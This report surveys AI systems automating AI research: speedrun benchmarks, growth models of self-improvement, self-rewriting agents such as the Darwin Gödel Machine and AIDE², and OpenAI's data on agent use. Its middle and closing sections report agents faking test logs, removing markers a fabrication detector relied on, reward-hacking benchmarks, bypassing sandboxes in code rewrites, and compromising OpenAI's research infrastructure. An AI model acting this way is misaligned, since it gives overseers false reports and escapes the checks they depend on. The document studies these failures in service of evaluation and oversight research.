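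Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, describes a larger test with 18 models and no internet access. The agents started from code that needed 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 in just under nine days, closing 82% of the gap. Opus 4.8, the best model in METR's test, closed 39%, and GPT-5.5 closed 8%.

Most of the models found similar ideas, but the best ones ran better experiments. They repeated borderline tests, removed changes that had stopped helping and went back to rejected ideas once the rest of the code had changed. Fable 5 also began testing pairs of changes that each made things worse alone but helped together. Prime Intellect still found no fundamentally new method in any run. For most models, it continued only the most promising run, so the scores reflect what a model can do on a good attempt.

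These results show agents getting much better at rediscovering and combining what people know. It is less clear whether they can push a record far beyond human work. Amazon's *recursive signs 410 million multi year collaboration with aws* reports that an automated research system built by the start-up Recursive set a new record in the speedrun by July 2026. This claim comes from the announcement of a deal between the two companies, so it deserves less weight than the runs that METR and Prime Intellect describe in detail. Prime Intellect also cites a test by the company Intology in which agents with about 2.7 days on one machine recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress.

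### Why another test shows a 52-fold speedup

Anthropic reported a far larger gain in 2026, on its own test of optimising the code that trains a small language model. Its AI model made the code run about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it run about 4 times as fast.

The two tests have very different starting points. Prime Intellect notes that Anthropic's test runs on ordinary processors (CPUs), while the speedrun uses eight specialised chips. More importantly, a person can't quadruple the speed of code in a working day unless the code has a lot of room for improvement. In the speedrun, two days of work now yield only a 1% improvement.

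The speedrun once had that kind of slack too. METR estimates that the first $50,000 of labour made training about 14 times as fast, and the next $200,000 sped it up by only a further 2.3 times. Anthropic's result therefore shows that a model can clear a backlog of improvements very quickly. But a leading AI company has already cleared much of its backlog, so its next gains will probably be more like the speedrun's later ones.

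### The condition for gains that speed up further gains

Suppose that A is the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A halves the computing needed for a given result. Economists often describe its growth with a formula based on work by Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

R is the research input, such as the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research speeds up growth. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. λ is lower if researchers often duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With a fixed team, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β, so growth keeps slowing if β is above 0.

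Now let machines do the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The research input is then proportional to A × C, where C is the amount of computing power, or compute. Putting A × C in place of R gives

growth rate of A = C^λ × A^(λ−β)

With compute fixed, growth speeds up only if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, because each gain then adds more to research than is lost by using up easy ideas. If r is below 1, growth slows down even though machines do all the work.

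The next table shows how long each doubling of A would take if the first took one year, with λ set to 1 and compute held fixed.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 year | 1.35 | 1.81 | 2.44 |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 1 year | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.66 |

In the bottom row, even an endless series of doublings would fit into less than eight years. No real technology can become infinitely efficient, so r would have to fall at some point, though the formula can't be used to predict when.

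Efficiency gains can be large even when r is below 1. Suppose r = 0.7 and a company doubles its compute once. Growth doubles immediately, and A rises above the path it would otherwise have followed. New ideas are harder to find at the higher A, so the extra growth shrinks. Growth keeps slowing on both paths, and the gap between them eventually stops widening when A is 2^(r/(1−r)) times as high as it would have been. For r = 0.7, that is 2^2.33, or about a fivefold gain in efficiency from one doubling of compute. For r = 0.9, the eventual gain would be 512-fold. So a self-improving system that never takes off could still change a great deal, especially if people keep adding chips.

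The simple formula assumes that more efficient software means more research, but this isn't always true. A trick that trains a small model faster may not help the agents that look for the next trick. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore split the loop into two steps: better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. They measure each step by its elasticity, the percentage change in the result when the input rises by 1%, and multiply the elasticities to get the strength of the loop. If the first is 0.5 and the second is 0.8, the loop has a strength of 0.4. Growth speeds up by itself only if the loop's strength exceeds β, so one weak step is enough to prevent it.

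### Estimates on both sides of 1

One can estimate r from past growth rates. When A grows at a steady rate, growth in research effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort. If software efficiency doubled twice in the time that research effort doubled once, r would be 2.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses the number of human researchers as a measure of research effort and finds that AI software probably improves faster than that effort grows, which would put r above 1. If so, AI systems that fully automated their own development could produce far more capable successors within months, even with a fixed supply of chips.

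But compute grew along with the number of researchers. If the extra chips produced some of the progress, dividing all of it by the growth in researchers alone overstates r. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that progress in algorithms has historically depended on continued growth in compute.

The speedrun avoids part of this problem by fixing the hardware for the final run, but its result is ambiguous. METR finds that each 1% improvement took about the same amount of human labour as training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. That would put β near 0 and make r enormous. METR doubts that the labour required would stay so stable over a wider range, since one doubling of speed is very little evidence.

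The same figures can give an r of only about 0.5. Total labour rose from about $50,000 to $250,000 in the later part of the contest, or 2.3 doublings, while speed doubled 1.2 times. This estimate leaves out the outside research that contestants drew on. Adding it to both totals would make the proportional rise in effort smaller and r higher. The contest shows that gains continued at a steady labour cost for over a year, but it can't show whether r is above or below 1.

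Cunningham and colleagues measure the capability of current AI systems on an index from the research group Epoch AI. They calculate that a one-point rise would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to speed up by itself. They estimate the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. That corresponds to an r of roughly 0.6 in the simple formula. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think the 9% has been rising, so it could cross the threshold fairly soon. Engineers may also misjudge how much faster they work, which is an even bigger problem for estimates of acceleration at a whole company.

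### Chips for experiments as the bottleneck

An AI system doing research also needs chips to test its ideas. If machine labour and chips are complements, software gains alone will soon stop speeding up research. With the elasticity of 0.5 from the earlier two-task example, unlimited machine labour could at most double the research done with a fixed supply of chips.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to measure this in 2025 with data from leading AI companies. Compute and research labour came out as substitutes in the version of their model that counted the total compute available for research, but as complements in the version that allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed to test ideas on the best current models.

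The disagreement is about whether small experiments are enough. If they are, better software eases the shortage of compute, because halving the compute needed for a training run lets the same chips do twice as many runs. If each new generation of models needs larger experiments, those experiments may use up the savings.

Small experiments are enough in the speedrun because a full training run takes less than two minutes. The two contestants whom METR interviewed had each used only about $3,000–4,000 of computing across all their records, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." But testing a new method for the main training of a leading model may take millions of dollars of computing. METR expects some other research, such as making trained models cheaper to run, to remain cheap to test. A shortage of chips would therefore slow some parts of AI research much more than others.

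Cunningham and colleagues add data and human labour to the list of possible bottlenecks. If agents can run experiments but lack the judgement to choose good ones, each additional agent adds less. In that case r could start above 1 and fall below it as the lack of judgement becomes the bottleneck, so progress would speed up for a while and then slow.

### Layers that pass the threshold together

So far compute has been fixed, and only software has improved. In a stack like Google's, AI also helps design the chips. Better chips can run more AI researchers, who improve both the software and the next chips.

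Suppose AI does all the research on both software and chip design, and the number of chips stays the same. Software has an r of 0.7 and chip design an r of 0.4, so neither could keep accelerating alone. But a gain in either layer now adds researchers to both. In this simple case the two values add up to 1.1, which is above 1, so in the formula the two layers together can accelerate without end. A third layer with an r of 0.2 would raise the sum to 1.3. An estimate of r for software alone can therefore miss the point at which the whole stack can keep accelerating.

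In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) work out when growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, for any number of linked technologies. They also include a loop through money, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if all the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and just 5% of research in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years.

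The six-year count starts only once machines do all the software research, so it isn't a forecast of when AI will take off. The formula also assumes that better chips help immediately, but real factories need time to make them, so the hardware feedback loop would be slower than the software one. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't change the outcome if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough. In the speedrun, agents have been slowest to take over the task of coming up with new methods.

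## Programs that rewrite themselves: does a better program also become a better improver?

If r is above 1, better AI speeds up the search for even better AI. This assumes that an AI system that gets better at its tasks also gets better at improving AI systems, which may not be true. Researchers can test the assumption on a small scale. AlphaEvolve rewrites other programs, while several newer systems rewrite their own code and may then use the new version to make the next change.

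### The rule that took credit for other rules' discoveries

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built an early program of this kind, EURISKO, in the early 1980s. It applied rules of thumb for making discoveries, and some of these rules created or changed other rules. Each rule had a score for its worth, which went up when the rule helped discover something valuable. With EURISKO's help, Lenat designed fleets that won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and 1982. He steered the program and discarded its poor ideas, and gave himself about 60% of the credit for winning.

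One of the rules that EURISKO wrote soon had nearly the highest score possible. Lenat eventually found that it earned this score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable discovery. The rules could edit the program's ordinary code, including any safeguard added there, so Lenat put a small part of the program where they couldn't change it.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

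Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied the idea to agents that write software. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests each change instead. It starts with a simple agent that can only run commands and edit files. The agent's language model never changes, only the code around it. Each round has four steps:

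1. The DGM picks a parent from its archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The parent examines the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score.

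Like AlphaEvolve's database, the archive keeps more than the current best agent. Two of the best agent's ancestors did worse than their own parents.

One run of the DGM took 80 rounds and about two weeks. The share of problems solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which uses real Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Many of the useful changes were ordinary, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, or trying several solutions and letting a model pick the best. The changes also helped with models that the DGM had not used during the run. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the improved agent solved 59.5% of SWE-bench problems, compared with 19% for the original.

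Some of the successes were fake. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company whose researchers worked on the project, described two cases in its 2025 announcement. In the first, an agent wrote a false log showing that its code had passed tests it had never run, then later read the log and concluded that the code worked. The researchers then asked the DGM to reduce such fabrications. One version removed the markers that their detector relied on, so the detector reported success when nothing had improved. The researchers could trace the change because the archive records every modification.

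Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tested whether self-editing mattered by running a version in which the original agent made all the changes. That version's scores rose at first but levelled off sooner. The researchers argue that rewriting an agent is itself a programming task, so a better programmer should also be better at rewriting itself.

### AIDE²: eight days, seven accepted rewrites

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system built by the company Weco AI whose agents do AI research. AIDE² rewrites an agent's harness, the code around the model that determines what to try next, what to put in each prompt and which result to submit.

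AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent gets some code, a score to raise and a fixed budget. Its tasks include training models, solving hard optimisation puzzles and improving other agents' harnesses. In the outer loop, a second agent proposes a rewrite of the research agent. AIDE² runs the rewritten agent on all the tasks and grades its results on data the agent never sees. If the grade beats the previous best, the next rewrite starts from the new version.

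The main run lasted eight days without human help. AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, which took two years of human work, scored 0.749.

Seven accepted rewrites are weaker evidence than they seem. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate that a system that tries 99 useless changes would still accept about four because of random grading errors. Two further runs of AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites. Much stronger evidence comes from four benchmarks that had no influence on which rewrites AIDE² kept.

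| Agent | Programming contests (ALE-Bench) | Machine learning contests (MLE-Bench) | Research code (FML-Bench) | Weather forecasting (WeatherBench 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1,536 | 0.678 | 15.0% | 0.262 |
| Version 47 (fifth accepted) | 1,713 | 0.730 | 19.7% | 0.798 |
| Version 85 (seventh accepted) | 1,790 | 0.722 | 19.9% | 0.793 |
| Weco's human-built agent | 1,511 | 0.708 | 19.6% | 0.404 |

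Version 85 beats the starting agent on every benchmark, but its lead over the human-built agent is less impressive. The two are practically tied on research code, and the human-built agent was easy to beat in programming contests because it did no better there than the stripped-down agent that AIDE² started from. The weather result is more striking because AIDE² had not used any weather or physics tasks to choose its rewrites. Both evolved versions found the same kind of improvement in all three attempts, while the other two agents came close in one attempt at most. The last two accepted rewrites seem to have helped only in programming contests, since version 47 did about as well as version 85 on the other three benchmarks.

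A better harness can partly make up for a weaker model. In programming contests with a $20 budget, the small model Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with version 85 of the harness, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 with the starting harness. In machine learning contests, however, the new harness made no clear difference to Fable 5's results.

The starting agent always worked on its best solution so far and put its whole history into every prompt. Version 85 switches between five styles of solution and gives the model a short summary of the history instead. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically 7 to 50 times shorter than the starting agent's, which left more of the budget for new attempts. But the rewrites also added clutter. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed a rule meant to filter out lucky scores, they found that it had never changed a choice. They can't tell which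 parts of version 85 matter, so an engineer would find it much harder to repair than Google's one-line scheduling rule.

AIDE² also reduced reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. The researchers asked agents to write faster kernels, timed each kernel alone, and then used it to train a full model. They counted a hack if the kernel was faster alone but either lost more than half of that speedup in training or crashed. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for version 85, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. There were only 38 cases, so the rates represent about 21, 12 and 15 hacks. The count also includes honest mistakes, because a kernel can fail in training without the agent trying to game the timer.

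### Giving the old and new versions the same job

A rising score doesn't prove that a program is getting better at making improvements, because the program it works on keeps changing too. Chen, Zhu and Zheng imagine two programs, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver would add 0.1 to A and 0.8 to B. If the original improver works on A and a later one on B, the later one looks eight times as good but isn't any better. A better improver may also achieve less than an earlier one because the program it works on is already close to the maximum score.

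The decisive test is to give the original improver and the new one the same starting program and budget, and compare what they produce. Srikanth and colleagues call this the ignition test. The human-built agent had run the outer loop throughout the eight days, so they tried version 47 in its place. Both agents tried to improve version 47, in three runs of 50 steps each. The average final grade was 0.780 with version 47 as the improver and 0.782 with the human-built agent. Version 47 got close to its final grade in about 20 steps and the human-built agent in about 40. But results varied so much between runs that the researchers call the test inconclusive, and more runs would have cost too much.

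AIDE² therefore produced a better research agent, but it has not been shown to have produced a better improver. The test also left out the starting agent, so Version 47 may be a much better improver than that agent and still only match the human-built one.

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, a 2023 paper by Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, found clearer differences. The researchers wrote a short program that prompts a language model for better versions of a piece of code and keeps the best one, then ran the program on itself. With GPT-4, the rewritten improver beat the original on five new kinds of problem. Its score rose from 21% to 75% on one logic problem, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on an assignment problem. With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, rewriting tended to make the improver worse. A program may therefore need a fairly capable model before it can improve itself.

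*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that can revise how it plans its own improvements. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a comparison in which the original improver added 4.9 points to one copy of a system, and the updated improver added 7.2 points to an identical copy on the same budget.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the DGM's assumption that better task skills bring better self-improvement. The researchers had agents that a hand-adapted DGM had developed for reviewing papers and designing robot rewards build new agents to grade solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. After 50 rounds the new graders had hardly improved. Agents from a version that could also rewrite its own improvement procedure produced much better graders. Chen, Zhu and Zheng object that those agents also brought along their task-solving code. But the November 2026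 version of *Hyperagents* attributes nearly all the benefit to the improvement procedure, based on a further test. Part of the gain may still have been easy to achieve, because the first grader scored zero only for giving its answers in the wrong format.

An improver that is better at one kind of work may also be no better at another. *RSIFlow* (2026) describes successive improvers that each worked on the same starting agent. On programming tasks, the agent scored 48 at the start, 46 after the second improver's changes and 68 after the third's. On answering questions, each of the first three improvers raised the score from about 35 to 44 or 45. The third also chose a different kind of change from the first two, so its programming result may be due more to that choice than to greater skill.

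Few researchers compare an old improver with a new one from the same starting point and on equal budgets. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of the 26 that claim a better improver, only four made this comparison. The new improver won in three, and the fourth, STOP, had mixed results. Another seven compared a run in which the improver could change with one in which it stayed fixed. *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026) makes a comparison of this kind and reports scores of 1.326 with a changeable improver and 1.207 with a fixed one. This suggests that letting the improver change can help, but the two runs work on different programs after the first few steps, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the improver's skill.

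The evidence so far shows that some programs become better improvers. To show that improvement is accelerating, researchers would have to repeat the same-job test over many generations and find that each new improver gains more than the last.

### Agents seldom change how a model learns

All the gains from AIDE² and the DGM came from changes to the code around a model, while the model itself stayed the same. Better ways of training models could matter more, because every later model would benefit. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can find such methods. The researchers gave each agent four hours and one advanced chip to improve the training method in a research project. They then ran the agent's code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the resulting model. A score of 0.1 means the model did as well as one trained with the original method, and 1 means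 a perfect result.

The average score was 0.166, and the best of six AI systems averaged 0.250. In 124 of 290 attempts, the agent scored below the original method. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 adjusted only such things as the length of training or the size of the model. The other 122 changed what the model learned from or how it learned, and they averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest.

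The share of agents that changed the learning process rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 64% at the highest, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. But agents that reason longer may also write better code in general, so changing the learning process may not explain the whole difference in scores. Four hours is also very little time for research, and a perfect score may be impossible on some of the tasks. The results still fit those of the speedrun, where agents were better at tuning known methods than at finding new ones.

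### Keeping the test out of the program's reach

A survey by Wang and colleagues, as summarised by Chen, Zhu and Zheng, sorts self-improving systems into five levels by what they can change. Systems at the lowest level change only their outputs, while those at the highest can change the criteria used to judge them. In their main experiments, the DGM, *Hyperagents* and AIDE² are all below the highest level. They can rewrite much of their own code, but people fixed the rules for evaluating new versions and choosing which ones to build on.

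This happens because, as Lenat discovered, a search for higher scores also finds flaws in the scoring. STOP once reported an "accuracy" of more than 1,000% because a program had returned its answers in a shape that made the scoring code miscount them. Nobody had instructed it to exploit the error, but the search kept whatever scored highest.

Hidden tests catch gains that don't carry over to new data. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that AIDE² rejected had beaten the current best on the scores that the research agent could see, so AIDE² would have accepted them if it had used those scores to choose. Chi and colleagues also kept their final evaluation away from the agents, which could test ideas only on a substitute that took fewer resources to run.

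A program that can edit the code imposing a limit can remove that limit, so permissions matter. Zelikman and colleagues asked GPT-4 for 10,000 rewrites of an improver that was supposed to run code only in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access. Forty-two of the rewrites appeared to bypass the sandbox, sometimes with a comment that this was more efficient. A written warning made no clear difference. The DGM's researchers therefore ran its agents in a sandbox that the agents did not control, with strict time limits.

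A system that judges its own work can get better at producing answers it approves of without becoming more accurate. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe an experiment in which a model learned from its own verdicts on its answers. The share it approved rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that was correct stayed at 20%. Using judges built on other companies' models was not enough to solve the problem, because they also accepted many of the wrong answers.

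### Must the outer layer be human?

An outside judge can catch the mistakes of a system's own judge only if it doesn't make the same ones. Suppose the system's judge overrates the system's answers by 20 percentage points more after training than before. An outside judge that shares half of that bias will overstate the improvement by 10 points, while one whose errors are unrelated won't overstate it. A person who prefers confident, fluent answers may share the bias, and a program that runs the code and checks the output may not, so the outside judge doesn't have to be human for every decision.

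The evaluator can improve along with the program. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that self-improvement slows or stalls once an agent has learned all it can from a fixed test. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) therefore develops new evaluators alongside its agents, but checks each one against hidden data with known answers. Review panels accepted 40.5% of its AI-written papers, up from 21.8%. That may overstate the improvement, because the panels included the system's own evaluators. When Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined its results on mathematical proofs without using its own grader, the system scored 4.03 and a human-designed system scored 4.08.

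Someone or something still has to supply the known answers, which is hard in fields without a reliable test. Tan and colleagues counted 55 self-improvement loops across 22 fields. In 53 of the loops, the system could check its work by running code, using a simulation or reproducing a known result. They found none in history, philosophy or economics, and only one narrow example in law. In such fields, people would have to provide most of the judgement.

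Keeping a test separate also doesn't ensure that it measures the right thing. Machines can fix some faults in a test. AIDE² detected that one failed case made a scoring script crash on all the others, and added a patch. But this meant its edits could affect a test that was supposed to be out of its reach. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a robot system that accepted new skills only after several rounds of tests, including trials in new scenes, yet never completed its target task in 123 rounds. The robot had learned to stop exactly on the edge of the zone that counted as reaching an object. People had to repair the system's code about twice for every new skill it accepted.

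## OpenAI's research teams: which tasks agents finish alone and which still need people

Programs that rewrite themselves mostly work on tasks that come with a score. Researchers at an AI company also have to choose problems, find faults in shared systems and make sense of confusing results, often with no automatic test. OpenAI has published two sets of figures on how much of this work its staff now hand to agents. The first, *Research acceleration* (2026), came out in September, and the second, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed in November. OpenAI sells the agents it is measuring, so it has a reason to make them look good, but it also published some low success rates and warned about several weaknesses in its data.

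### Six phases of AI research

To see what researchers use agents for, OpenAI sorted the agents' output using a list of research activities from Epoch AI. Epoch took its inspiration from O*NET, a long-standing system for classifying all kinds of work, and divided AI research into six phases:

1. Decide: choose what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
2. Design: come up with research ideas and write engineering specifications.
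3. Build: write code and put together datasets.
4. Run: carry out training runs and tests, and operate the hardware and the systems that serve models to users.
5. Analyse: study experiments, models, their use after release, and work from outside the company.
6. Communicate: report findings, feedback, progress and decisions.

OpenAI then counted the tokens (words and pieces of words) that agents produced for each kind of activity. In January 2026, the agents mainly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August, their output had grown in every category, notably in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of the output.

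That small share is only weak evidence that people keep the Decide phase, because token counts measure planning poorly. A decision to drop a project may take one sentence, while the project's code runs to thousands of lines, so planning could be a tiny part of what agents wrote even if they made every such decision at OpenAI. OpenAI's direct statement that people set its research priorities is better evidence.

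### More agents, running for longer

OpenAI measures agents' running time in agent-workdays of eight hours. Until June 2026, agents ran for fewer hours in total than the research staff worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, equivalent to about one agent running day and night for each person at work. In October the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). More than two thirds of researchers typically had at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of their day.

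OpenAI's August figure measures how long agents ran, so an agent that spends all night on a dead end adds as many hours as one that spends the night finding an important bug. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) nevertheless describes the figure as more than three days of "research output" per human day. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* more carefully treats it as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands over, not of how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI also uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

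Spending rose much faster than running time. The investor Tunguz (2026) puts the median researcher's use at $14 a day in late March. OpenAI's own figure was more than $600 in mid-August and $2,400 by October, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day in August and $23,000 in October. These figures are based on the prices an outside customer would pay, and OpenAI's own costs are probably lower. The totals also rise when researchers switch to more expensive models, even if the agents do no more work.

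METR valued the labour of speedrun contestants at $150 an hour, or $1,200 for an eight-hour day. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's agents now cost twice that. OpenAI's researchers probably earn more than METR's rate, but agents have become a major research expense.

OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep the best agents for three months. This is the reverse of Cotra's test, which takes away the people to see how necessary they are. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute. If a team's output depended only on its headcount, the 40% answer would mean that six people with agents were worth at least ten without them, making each person about 1.7 times as productive.

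If an agent-workday were worth as much as a human one, each researcher would get through 6.7 days of work in a day, and a team could give up 85% of its people without losing output. So the respondents seem to value an hour of an agent's time far less than an hour of a colleague's. But the question was hypothetical, and people may be reluctant to say they would give up colleagues.

### Monitoring succeeds far more often than serving code

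OpenAI also estimated how often agents complete tasks without human help, grouping the tasks by how long a person would need. For two-to-four-hour tasks, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%.

Agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. If people have to do every failed task themselves, the number left for them fell by 30%, from 77 of every 100 tasks to 54.

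Success varies even more with the type of work. Between the start of August and mid-October, agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. This is probably because training runs produce a steady stream of measurements and the same faults tend to recur, while serving code has to be fast and correct on many chips at once. AlphaEvolve did make a serving kernel 32% faster, but its engineers had first supplied a working program and an evaluator, and a researcher's everyday request may include neither.

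Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, presents the 25% as a weakness in core software engineering. This is too broad, because serving code is one specialised kind of software, and agents write a great deal of other code at OpenAI.

Suppose a team has 100 hours of work, split equally between the two types, and that a success saves all the time a task would take while a failure saves none.

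| Type of work | Hours before | Success rate | Hours saved | Hours left for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 50 | 79% | 39.5 | 10.5 |
| Writing serving code | 50 | 25% | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| Total | 100 | 52% | 52 | 48 |

People still have 48 hours of work, and serving code takes up 78% of it, up from half. Even if agents did the monitoring perfectly, the total would only fall to 37.5 hours. Raising their success rate on serving code from 25% to 50% would reduce it slightly more, to 35.5 hours. OpenAI expects the same pattern across its research, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up more of researchers' time and becoming the main bottlenecks. Compute may also become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease.

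People could save less time than this, because they have to check what agents produce. If checking takes a tenth of the time each task used to take, it adds 10 hours, and people are left with 58. Mistakes can also waste more than the hours in the table. If an agent misses a fault in a training run, days of work by thousands of chips could be lost.

But an agent that can't finish a task alone may still save time. OpenAI reported in September that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. It counted every intervention the same way, whether it was a one-line correction or an hour of debugging, so many of the tasks that agents can't finish alone may need only a little human help.

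### How reliable the success rates are

For the September report, OpenAI had an AI agent judge whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI counted only tasks with some evidence of the real outcome and left out those whose result remained uncertain. If, for example, 30 of every 100 tasks were uncertain and half of the other 70 succeeded, the reported success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 65%. The November comparison uses an updated method, so its figures aren't directly comparable with September's.

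An AI judge can also accept work that is wrong, as several self-improving systems did. Suppose the judge passed one failed task in ten and made no other mistakes. The true success rates for two-to-four-hour tasks would then be about 14% in March and 40% in October, both lower than the published figures, but the improvement would be larger. The published figures would overstate the improvement only if the judge began passing a larger share of failed tasks, which could happen if newer agents write more convincing reports about failed work.

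A more serious problem, which OpenAI acknowledges, is that researchers changed what they delegated. If they had asked only for serving code in March, and 39% of their requests in October had been for monitoring, the overall success rate would have risen from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. That example is extreme, but agents did do much more monitoring as the year went on. But OpenAI also says its researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower the success rate. Without success rates for a fixed set of tasks, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which effect was larger.

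OpenAI's figures on experiments have a similar problem. In August 2026, the number of experiments per researcher who ran any was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. The number rose as use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, spread. But OpenAI's compute had also grown significantly, and researchers with more compute would run more experiments even without agents. OpenAI expects overall research progress to grow more slowly than these measures of activity.

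### Half of three-hour tasks, but reliable only for minutes

METR often describes AI progress by the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared such estimates with OpenAI's November data, using a success rate of 80%. An estimate from benchmark scores put the best model at 26.7 hours on 1 September. That is 133 times the figure from OpenAI's real research tasks, which works out at about 12 minutes. When Naam compared estimates for the same model, the gap was still 33-fold.

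Agents at OpenAI finish nearly half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours, but they succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes. That failure rate would be a problem for a researcher who runs four agents and can't check everything they do.

These two figures also suggest that length isn't the main obstacle. If a two-hour task were a chain of ten 12-minute steps, each with an independent 80% chance of success, agents would finish it about 11% of the time (0.8^10), but they do far better. Either they fix many of their own mistakes, or some long tasks are easy for them and some short ones are hard. The large difference between monitoring and serving code supports the second explanation, though both could be true.

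Naam argues that benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed, while real work is messier. This probably explains much of the gap. But some real tasks may be ones nobody could complete, and a researcher who steps in may only be saving time on a task the agent would eventually have finished. The 12-minute figure may therefore understate what agents can do, even if it is a good measure of how far researchers can leave them alone.

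### Agents take over routine repair

Researchers at OpenAI used to depend on colleagues when an experiment broke, and several teams held office hours for such problems. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team ended its sessions and now spends the time improving its systems. Researchers also post fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical support. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those requests have gone instead.

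OpenAI's staff say agents are particularly good at finding faults in the company's research infrastructure. This is repair in the full sense, because the agent has to find the cause as well as change the code. A fall in requests for help is better evidence than running time, since researchers with a broken experiment have little reason to stop asking unless they can get help elsewhere. But the figures don't show whether the remaining requests are harder. If agents handle the routine faults, the support teams would be left with the difficult ones, as Bainbridge observed of plant operators.

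### Where the ideas came from

The Rundown AI reports that researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", meaning careless, low-quality output. Someone has to read this output before discarding it, and a researcher running several agents at once can receive a lot of it.

The interviews also covered a sample of the ideas behind recent models. Researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that for GPT-6.2 Astra, Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in coming up with ideas would last.

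The sample is small, and "helped to generate" could mean anything from proposing the central idea to running the experiment that prompted it. Still, this is a change from the speedrun, where METR rated none of the agents' four record-setting ideas as deep. Agents at OpenAI seem to have begun contributing to the Design phase, at least alongside people.

### A two-week pause and where the chips went

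People at OpenAI intervened after discovering on 20 July 2026 that agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure. They temporarily shut down the service that provided isolated environments for training, then restored it with many more restrictions. They also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models the company intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well.

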